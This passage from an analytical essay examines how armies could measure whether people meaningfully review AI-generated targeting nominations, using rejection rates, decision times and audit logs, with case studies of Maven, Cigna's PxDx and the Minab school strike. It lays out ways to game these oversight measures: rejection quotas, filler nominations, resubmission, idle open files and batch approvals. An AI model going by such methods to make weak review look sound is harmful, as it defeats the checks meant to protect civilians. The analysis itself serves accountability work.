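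Rejection rates by shift and by hour can reveal fatigue or pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of close attention in people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests. If the same reviewers reject 12 percent of files in their first two hours and 4 percent in their last two, on a similar mix of targets, fatigue is a likely explanation. A heavy workload can also raise the rate, because overloaded staff may reject anything complicated or return files to the analysts just to clear the queue, and either habit can look like vigilance.

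The rejection rate depends on the mix of targets, because some types are easier to get right. In 2024, the surveillance court's judges modified or partly denied 64 of 254 applications that combined electronic surveillance with a physical search, but only 2 of 35 applications aimed at Americans abroad. If the government had filed more applications of the second type, the overall rate would have fallen even if the judges reviewed applications just as they did. An army's rejection rate will shift similarly if it strikes mostly rocket launchers one month and mostly individuals the next.

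Breaking down rejections by the system's confidence score is most informative, because it can distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer C, who each reject 115 of the 1,000 nominations overall. Suppose the software gives 200 nominations a low score, of which 80 are wrong, and 800 a high score, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Low score (40% wrong) | High score (2.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A rejects | 31% | 6.6% |
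| Reviewer C rejects | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A rejects more of the low-scoring files even if the score is hidden, because more of those files contain something to object to. C rejects the same share of low-scoring and high-scoring files. A's two rejection rates differ by 24.4 points, and the two groups' error rates differ by 37.5 points. Dividing the first difference by the second gives 65 percent, which is A's detection rate minus A's false-rejection rate. The same calculation gives zero for C. An army that knew the error rate in each group could therefore learn something about its reviewers without knowing which nominations were wrong.

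The calculation assumes that A is equally good at both groups, which is doubtful. A wrong nomination with a high score probably scored high because of misleading evidence, and the same evidence may mislead a human reviewer.

A reviewer can also produce a gap by rejecting 115 of the low-scoring files without opening them. This reviewer will stop about 46 of the 100 mistakes and look more discriminating than A, but the software could have dropped most of those files itself with a higher threshold. Hiding the score from reviewers, at least for a sample of files, would remove this shortcut.

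### How the rate can be gamed

The easiest way to distort the rate is to discourage refusals. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to overrule it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A near-zero override rate from one of those offices would have reflected the managers' instructions and given the ministry no information about the software.

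Smaller deterrents probably also lower the rejection rate. In a workflow that Shahid and colleagues describe, reviewers give a reason when they reject a draft but not when they approve one. The written reason is a useful record, but requiring it only for rejections gives a tired reviewer with forty files left a motive to approve. Requiring a sentence for either decision would remove the difference. EDPS's checklist also includes a formal way for operators to halt a system without fear of reprisal.

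The remaining methods are inferred from how the rate works. Public information about targeting software does not show that any army has used them on purpose. A commander criticized for a low rate could set a quota for rejections. If Reviewer B, who approves everything, must now reject 5 percent, B can pick 50 files at random. This raises the rate, but on average it stops 5 wrong nominations and 45 correct ones, and 10 percent of the approved list is still wrong.

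Adding filler also raises the rejection rate, without losing any targets. If somebody adds 100 absurd nominations to the 1,000, such as men who died years ago or buildings the army has already destroyed, B can refuse those at a glance and approve everything else. B's rejection rate rises to 9 percent. The detection rate rises from zero to 50 percent, because B has stopped 100 of the 200 wrong nominations, but B still approves all the original mistakes. This can happen without anyone intending it, since lowering the threshold on days short of targets, as Lavender's officers described, sends reviewers more weak cases, some of them easy to refuse.

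Raising the threshold lowers the rejection rate, because the software withholds its weaker nominations, and it usually improves the approved list. That may be good practice, but it becomes misleading if the army cites the lower rate as evidence about its reviewers, or raises the threshold just long enough to pass a test like the one in Shahid and colleagues' sample rule. Analysts can also lower the rate by quietly dropping doubtful cases before they become formal nominations. Any published rate should therefore include the threshold and the number of cases that people dropped before nomination.

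Resubmission is the most damaging of these methods because it makes the rejection rate look better while the approved list gets worse. Suppose analysts resubmit every refused nomination up to two more times, and Reviewer A judges it afresh each time, with the same 70 percent chance of stopping a wrong one. A wrong nomination then has only a 34 percent chance of being stopped all three times, so about 66 of the 100 wrong nominations are approved, compared with 30 if refusals were final. A refuses about 201 of 1,166 submissions, which raises the reported rejection rate from 11.5 to 17 percent. The share of wrong nominations on the approved list doubles to 6.8 percent.

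A real reviewer would probably remember some of the files, and an analyst who has found new evidence can legitimately resubmit one. Resubmission is most dangerous when an unchanged file goes to a different officer on the next shift. The surveillance court partly guards against this. According to Walton, it keeps its lawyers' written analysis and the judge's notes on each application, so that a judge who later considers a renewal can see the earlier problems. A targeting staff could similarly attach every refusal, with its reason, to the target's file, and calculate the rejection rate per target instead of per submission.

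## What does the time spent on each decision show?

Reviewer C, who refuses files at random, can match the careful Reviewer A's rejection rate without reading anything. Matching A's hours is harder, because C would have to sit in front of an open screen for days. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would have to share how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target before anyone could say whether AI was rushing people past proper checks.

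### What a timer measures

Suppose a nomination arrives at 9:00. An analyst opens it at 11:00 and closes it at 11:40, but spends 25 of those minutes on the phone about something else. A lawyer reads the file for six minutes at 13:00. At 13:30 the commander opens it and approves it after 20 seconds. An army could truthfully say that this target took four and a half hours, and a critic could say it took 20 seconds. The file was open for about 46 minutes, and people worked on it for about 21.

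The time from opening a file to clicking a decision is the easiest measure to log, but it includes phone calls and breaks. Active time leaves these out by stopping the clock when the reviewer hasn't touched the mouse or keyboard for, say, a minute. It can undercount careful review, because an analyst may study one satellite image for two minutes without touching either. Total time across a team includes earlier work on the file, but ten people who each glance at it for a minute add up to the same total as one person who reads it for ten. The delay between nomination and approval mostly measures how long the file waited in the queue.

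For detecting rubber-stamping, the best of these is probably active time, logged separately for each person at each step.

### What an average hides, and what it can prove

Two reviewers could each average three minutes per file over 100 files, with one spending between two and five minutes on every file and the other spending 20 seconds on each of 90 files and 27 minutes on each of the remaining ten. The second reviewer might have sensibly concentrated on the hard cases or might not have read the other 90 files, and the average would be three minutes either way.

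A very low average is more informative because it limits how many files anyone could have read. The share of files that received at least a given amount of time cannot exceed the average divided by that amount. If the average is 45 seconds, at most 37.5 percent of the files can have received two minutes or more.

The best-known use of such an average comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's condition, and passed mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way,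 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials at once took about ten seconds.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the system handled inexpensive, routine tests and sped up payment to doctors, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. This defends the policy but does not explain the timings. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a doctor needs even one minute to read a claim, the doctors could have read at most 6,000 of them, or 2 percent. Earlier work on the claims could have justified the speed only if a person had done it, and ProPublica reported that software did the matching.

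Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that health plans promising a decision by a medical director did not allow an algorithm to make it. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so the ruling did not settle how long the doctors had spent. In this dispute, timings that a company had logged for its own purposes reached a newspaper and then a court, but an army's logs are usually classified.

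### Reading time and difficult files

The share of approvals that took less time than a competent person needs to read the file is more informative than the average decision time. Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, so a 600-word summary takes two and a half minutes. Somebody who approves it in 20 seconds has had time to read about 80 words.

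Reading speed is only a rough guide to the minimum time a review should take, because an experienced officer knows which paragraph matters. A headquarters could set a better minimum by timing how quickly its best analysts find what they need in a sample of files, including some with mistakes. Different kinds of target would need different minimums. An approval that takes less than the minimum is good evidence that the reviewer did not check the file. Taking longer proves very little, since a reviewer can look at a screen for five minutes while thinking about something else.

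The minimum review time should apply only to approvals. A reviewer can properly reject a file in five seconds if the photograph is three years old, because one disqualifying fact is enough, but a proper approval requires checking everything that might disqualify the target. Careful reviewers will therefore often take longer to approve a file than to reject an equally complicated one. If a reviewer's approvals are much quicker than their rejections, approval may have become the default, although having to write a reason for each rejection would produce the same pattern.

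It is also revealing if a reviewer takes no longer over difficult files than over easy ones. Evaluators can check for this without knowing which nominations were wrong. A file is probably difficult if the software gave it a low score, its sources conflict, or the images are poor. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy drops below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. If reviewers confirm detections as quickly on a snowy day as on a clear one, they are probably not looking at the images.

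Here is how reviewers A, B and C would compare on the 1,000 nominations used earlier, 800 with a high score and 200 with a low one. The times are illustrative, and the analysts have put the minimum reading time at two minutes.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, high-scoring files | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Average time, low-scoring files | 9 minutes | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
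| Approvals under two minutes | Almost none | All | All |
| Total time for 1,000 files | 83 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

Review times easily distinguish A from C, but not B from C. Adding the rejection rate distinguishes all three, as long as none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

They would not identify a fourth reviewer with automation bias, who spends as long on every file as A does and then defers to the machine. The logs would show A's times and B's rejection rate, and a supervisor might conclude that the reviewer was diligent and the software was excellent.

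The table also shows that A spends 83 hours checking and stops 70 wrong nominations, a little over an hour for each one. B's method takes a twentieth of the time. A commander short of officers has an obvious reason to prefer it, particularly as the harm from B's method falls on people outside the headquarters.

### Maven's throughput

Most published figures on the speed of American targeting concern the Maven Smart System, and most come from Manson. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day with them. She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

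Her February 2024 article for Bloomberg reported an estimate by a senior targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven's help and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Both figures are his own estimates of his best pace, and neither indicates what he looked at. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. A person may need very little time to confirm a tank on a known training range, but confirming that a building still holds an enemy headquarters is a different task, and a count of approvals per hour does not distinguish between the two.

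*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. The fivefold speedup fits the jump from 1,000 to 5,000 but probably does not confirm it independently, since both come from Manson's reporting.

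The word "process" is ambiguous. Manson said in Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026) that the language model can help with "everything short of sign-off", including matching weapons to targets and suggesting courses of action. So a processed target might be a detection on a map, a file ready for a lawyer, or something in between. People could have approved far fewer targets than were processed, but the military hasn't published the number they approved.

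The number of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran gives some sense of the gap. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is about one fifteenth of the 5,000 that the system could reportedly process. American forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day. Strikes are an imperfect measure of approvals, because commanders may cancel attacks they have approved, and one approved target may be struck several times.

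### The staffing sum

The average time available for each nomination is the number of reviewers multiplied by their working time, divided by the number of nominations. If a commander assigns four reviewers to 5,000 nominations for an eight-hour shift, each nomination can get about 23 seconds of reviewer time. Staffing and the number of nominations set this limit before the review begins.

The table gives the reviewer-hours that different daily totals would need, if one person reviewed each target and did nothing else.

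| Time per target | 5,000 a day | 1,000 a day | 340 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 45 seconds | 63 hours | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 minutes | 167 hours | 33 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 minutes | 833 hours | 167 hours | 57 hours |

Reviewing 5,000 nominations a day for ten minutes each would take 104 eight-hour shifts. CSIS quotes an assessment that in 2023 and 2024 exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If all 20 did nothing but review for an eight-hour shift, they could spend just under two minutes on each of the 5,000 nominations. Some of them would have other work to do, so the actual time would be shorter.

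In the right-hand column, by contrast, ten minutes for each target struck on an average day in Iran comes to about seven shifts, which the United States could easily staff. Even the first day's 1,000 targets would have needed only 21. So the number of strikes, which critics often cite, does not show that reviewers were rushed. Whether they were depends on how many reviewers there were and how many nominations they had to review to arrive at those strikes.

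A headquarters can check its logs to see whether reviewers spend less time on each file when more files are waiting. If they do, on a similar mix of targets, they are adjusting to the backlog and not to the evidence. It would be wrong to discipline them for this. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes a "Time Test", under which legal reviews of targeting software would set realistic time standards for a meaningful assessment. The article doesn't specify a number, but the test rightly places responsibility above the reviewer, because only the people who set staffing levels and daily targets can make sure that reviewers have enough time.

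### What hurry does to people who have a machine's advice

Experiments on time pressure only partly support the worry about haste. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with software advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the study found a 7 percent rate of automation bias, defined as giving up a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, with pathologists relying more heavily on the wrong advice. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on frequency.

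Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from people who didn't. An army therefore can't assume that a screen layout that works in a calm trial will work during an offensive.

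The closest civilian task to target review is probably baggage screening. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the software's advice appeared before the inspection, the shorter time made people's decisions worse, just as it did for people working without software. When the advice appeared after the inspection, the shorter time did not make decisions worse. Targeting normally uses the less favourable order, with the software's recommendation first. People using the software also mostly made worse decisions than the software alone, so adding a hurried human does not necessarily improve decisions.

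More time helps in some settings. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' results while showing them an AI's prediction, and varied how many seconds they had. People with more time were more likely to depart from the AI's prediction when it was wrong. They also suggest giving people more time on cases where the AI is less confident. An army could do this by sending low-scoring nominations to reviewers with shorter queues.

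Except for the pathologists, these participants mostly had no professional stake in the task, and a wrong answer killed nobody. An officer might slow down for fear of killing civilians, or speed up for fear of letting a rocket crew escape. Still, the studies make it hard to believe that time alone decides the outcome.

### When a short last step follows long work

The usual reply to figures like 20 seconds is that the last click comes at the end of a long process, which is often true. American military doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staffs usually do 24 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with unexpected targets during an operation. A commander may approve a deliberate target in seconds because three people have already spent a day on it. Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that many of the targets in Iran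 would have been moving and may not have been on any earlier list, so the reply would apply to only some of them.

Software can also speed up targeting without weakening the human check, if the time it saves comes from collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and about 3 percent analysing it. If software did all of the collecting, an analyst who used to spend 97 minutes collecting data and three minutes analysing it could handle more than 30 times as many targets and still spend three minutes analysing each one.

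But some of the 97 minutes were probably useful, because an analyst who fetches an image herself sees its date and notices if a second image is missing. It was also never clear that three minutes of analysis per target was enough. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but does not measure either.

The number of people involved matters too. Drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that humans had been present at six points in the military's decision-making loop, and that with Maven, computers were replacing them at three and leaving a human in a supervisory role at one. If the software has taken over the earlier steps, a short final approval no longer follows lengthy work by people.

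An army that relies on the reply could support it with logs for a random sample of approved targets. The logs would need to show how long each person was active at each earlier step, and that at least one of them looked at the evidence of identity, not just a summary. They should also show that nothing important in the file changed between that check and the approval, and how old the evidence was at the time of the strike.

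The age of the evidence may matter more than the time a reviewer spends on it. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people. Fresh Air reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the cause was probably outdated intelligence, and that the coordinates were more than a decade old. Klare reports that the school had once been part of a military base and that American intelligence maps did not show the change. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause, and the role of AI remains unclear. Because the mistake was in the intelligence maps, a reviewer could have studied the file for an hour and found it consistent. The time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check a source outside the file, such as a recent image or a public map.

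### How people can game the timer

Any army that published its review times, or punished officers for low ones, would give people a reason to inflate them. The simplest way is to leave files open. Reviewer B can open a file, answer email for five minutes and approve it, and the elapsed time will look like A's. Opening ten files in separate windows is quicker still because all the clocks run at once, but the recorded times will then add up to more than the reviewer worked. For example, 200 files at five minutes each would come to almost 17 hours of review in an eight-hour shift. Measuring active time makes this more tedious, but a reviewer can still scroll up and down without reading.

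Headquarters can also inflate review times by locking the approve button for, say, 60 seconds, so that every approval meets a one-minute minimum. If reviewers are only waiting for the lock to lift, many approvals will come at 61 or 62 seconds, however difficult the file. A delay before the machine's conclusion appears can be useful, though, because it gives the reviewer a chance to form a view. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before following an AI, including one that made them wait for its advice. Together, these designs led to less over-reliance than simply explaining the advice. There is much less reason to expect a locked button to change the reviewer's view once the conclusion is on the screen.

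Batch approval can make review times look too long or too short. An officer who selects 50 nominations, looks at the list for four minutes and clicks once has spent about five seconds on each. If the software records the full four minutes for every nomination, all 50 will look carefully reviewed. Dividing the time by the batch size gives the correct average, and any published time should come with the share of approvals made in batches. An army could disable batch approval for strikes on people.

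Splitting the work among several people is harder to judge because good targeting staffs also do it. Suppose ten officers each spend one minute on a target. If one checks the identity, another the building and another the weapon, the ten minutes may be well spent. If each assumes that somebody else has checked the identity, the team spends ten minutes without anyone checking it. And if an army logs each officer's minute as a separate decision, the recorded time per decision falls from ten minutes to one. To tell these cases apart, a log has to show which officer opened the evidence of identity, as well as how long the whole team took.

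## What do records of the evidence consulted show?

An audit log automatically records what each reviewer opened, entered and decided, and when. If two officers each spent five minutes on the same file, one reading the intercept that identifies the target and the other reading the software's summary twice, the log would show the difference but a timer would not.

### What a useful log contains

For the flour warehouse that software has mistaken for a weapons store, an entry detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct the approval might look like this.

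| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Nomination and system version | Building 14, score 71, software version 3.2, threshold 65 |
| Evidence available on screen | Summary, one satellite image, two intercepts |
| Warnings | "Image older than 30 days", dismissed at 11:02 |
| Sources opened | Summary for 40 seconds, image for 90 seconds, intercepts not opened |
| Changes | Strike moved from 14:00 to 02:00 |
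| Reason | "Lorries consistent with arms delivery" |
| Decision | Approved by officer 4471 at 11:06 |

This would count as one more approval in the rejection rate, and the timer would record a few minutes of work. An inspector can see from the log that the officer dismissed a warning about the image, relied on it anyway, and never read the intercepts.

Each log entry should include the software version and threshold because settings change, as Lavender's threshold did, and the same rating might lead to a man's nomination one day but not another. The log should also keep a copy of the evidence as it stood at the time of the review. Otherwise, if an analyst later replaces a satellite image, an investigator will see a picture that the reviewer never had.

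The draft standard by Shahid and colleagues, which a company wrote for civilian work, calls for storing a content hash, a short code computed from a document, so that any later change to the document can be detected. Its log is append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not edit or delete old ones. It stores a reviewer's edits as a comparison of the text before and after, with a reason attached. Shahid and colleagues note that ordinary office software may keep only the final text and may not distinguish a reviewer who declined to decide from one who ran out of time. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk civilian systems but does not cover military ones.

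Even a very good log omits work done away from the screen. An officer who asks a translator in person what an intercept means may have made the best check of the day, but the log won't show it. A gap in the log is therefore a reason to ask the officer what they did, but only sometimes a reason to discipline them.

### The system's summary and independent evidence

Counting the items a reviewer opened can greatly overstate how much evidence they saw. A suspect's score, a map of his movements, a list of his contacts and a written summary may all come from one phone, which someone else, such as his brother, may be carrying. A log of clicks would count these as four pieces of evidence unless it also traced each item to its origin.

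For each approval, it helps to know whether the reviewer read only the system's conclusion, also read the raw material behind it, or consulted an outside source that the system had not used. Reading the raw material can reveal a bad translation or a combine harvester that the software mistook for a rocket launcher. But finding out that a phone has changed hands or that a building has a new occupant takes an outside source, such as someone who knows the street. The share of approvals in which somebody consulted an outside source is probably the most informative number an army could get from its logs.

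Modern targeting software makes it harder to record which evidence an officer consulted. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven fuses more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. A single click on that picture might show an officer one source or a blend of twelve. An officer who reads a language model's summary of the underlying documents has consulted the software's account of the evidence, so the log should not record the documents as read.

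### How much people check in the laboratory

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while a software aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. The researchers measured checking directly by recording which readings participants looked at and comparing these with the ones needed for a full check. If a diagnosis needed five readings and a participant looked at three, that person had done 60 percent of the check.

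Participants checked less than they needed to. Some followed the aid when it gave a false diagnosis, and these participants had tended to check least, though incomplete checking did not always lead to this error. Participants whose training had included a few failures of the aid checked significantly more than the others, but the researchers thought such training might not prevent the errors completely.

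How much people check helps predict whether they will catch a mistake, but a complete check is no guarantee. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Degree of Automation and System Experience* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two more experiments with aids of this kind. The researchers concluded that people came to follow wrong advice in three ways. Some did not look at all the relevant readings, some looked at readings that contradicted the aid and discounted them, and others looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. An audit log can reveal only the first of these failures, because in the other two the reviewer would appear diligent, having opened the right evidence before approving.

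Eye-tracking studies of professionals suggest that people commonly look at something without noticing it. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty did not notice it, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. No software was advising them. They missed the gorilla because they were looking for something else, as an officer searching an image for military lorries might overlook the markings of a playground.

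Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 experienced airline pilots during an hour in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots often failed to check which mode the autopilot was in. At other times they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) tested people with a decision aid during the day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The sleepless participants checked the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias, but they did worse on a second task performed at the same time. An army might therefore find that its exhausted officers open more evidence than its rested ones, and wrongly conclude that they are coping. Weeks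 of war may also affect people differently from one night without sleep.

### The Minab school

The strike on the Minab school on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case of reviewers approving a target on bad evidence. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its report by late October, so most public information about the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

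The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Anyone who compared old and new satellite images could have seen that it had since been separated. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) compares images from October 2013 and October 2016. The first shows a single walled compound with guard posts. In the second, new walls separate two buildings from the rest, there are three new gated entrances, and two guard posts are gone. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times.

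The official American database still classified the site as military. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, June 2026), another Bloomberg investigation, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and written remarks about them in 2019. The remarks never reached commanders because the analyst entered them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the United States uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

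That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The database's more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical records on that country took more than a year.

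Before the war with Iran, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, but the officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

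Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the school, partly because the team had been cut from ten people to one and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut several such teams by roughly 90 percent. Civilian-harm reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that cuts at the centre had also stopped its work updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

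Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, while parents were collecting their children because of news that Tehran was being bombed. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same figures, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

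### What part the software played

Accounts of the software's role differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that, according to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, analysts had missed the changes. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and AI was mostly helping with moving or unknown targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

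Later reports describe a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg's sources said that it recommended the site and that some staff relied on it too much. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

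Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplies and Palantir built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from the findings then available that no chatbot had played a decisive role in selecting the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment and that Bloomberg had not reported that the software ordered the attack.

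Most of these claims are compatible. People left the building's old classification uncorrected for years, Maven carried it into a list of recommended targets, and people approved the list. Palantir's denial may be accurate in that the software worked as designed. The harm came partly from staff who believed the software checked for old data, which gave them a reason not to check themselves. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff relied on a check the machine had never made.

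The harder dispute is about what the people approving the targets knew. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site unless they compared old and new images. But *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a July CNN report whose sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about the need to re-verify old records, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had refreshed mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites such as this one largely unverified. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* places the outdated records in MIDB and MARS.

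These warnings are hard to reconcile with Centcom staff waiting for Maven to flag stale data. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screens, or senior officers saw them and junior staff did not. A log of which warnings appeared, to whom, and who dismissed them would resolve the discrepancy.

### What was not in the file

Nobody outside the government knows what the audit log for the Minab target contains, or whether a usable one exists. Based on the reporting, a good log could have recorded the age of the image, any dismissed warning, and how long each person looked, but not the analyst's 2019 remarks, because no reviewer could open them from the file.

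In the Berlin experiments, the researchers knew which readings a full check required because they had built the system, but nobody has such a list for targeting. Suppose the Minab file held six items and a conscientious officer opened all six. By the researchers' measure, the officer checked 100 percent of the evidence. If the 2019 remarks and a current satellite image also belonged on the list, the officer checked six of eight items, and the two missing ones were the only ones that mattered. An inspector who reads only the log will find nothing wrong, because it records only what the reviewer opened.

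An army can make some gaps in the evidence visible by deciding in advance what each approval must record. This could include the date of the newest image, the result of a search of public maps, and the name of the person who reviewed the risk to civilians, or a blank where nobody did. For Minab, the old image and the missing reviewer would have stood out. American doctrine already has a similar but optional procedure, called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

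Software could fill in part of the list. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and the function has already caught some anomalies. The source gave no figures for anomalies caught, anomalies missed or false alarms. The Pentagon announced a similar effort in June. Such tools might well have found the school on a public map. They could have found the 2019 remarks only if someone had connected them to the system that held those remarks. A written list has the same limit, since it contains only the sources that somebody thought of.

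### Reviewers A, B and C

For the 1,000 nominations used earlier, a log would separate the careful Reviewer A from the other two at once. The figures are illustrative.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals after opening raw evidence | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Approvals after consulting an outside source | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejections | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| Rejections after opening any evidence | 115 | None made | 0 |

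The log shows that Reviewer C refused 115 people and places without opening any evidence about them. An inspector can easily check most of C's written reasons against the file without knowing whether the target was genuine. For example, if C rejects a file because "the photograph is out of date", the inspector can look at the date. Reviewer A's reasons will usually match the evidence, but C's will match only by chance.

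Like the timer, the log would not identify the reviewer with automation bias, who opens everything that A opens and then defers to the machine. An inspector would have to find mistaken recommendations and show that this reviewer had read evidence of the mistake and approved them anyway.

### How people can game the log

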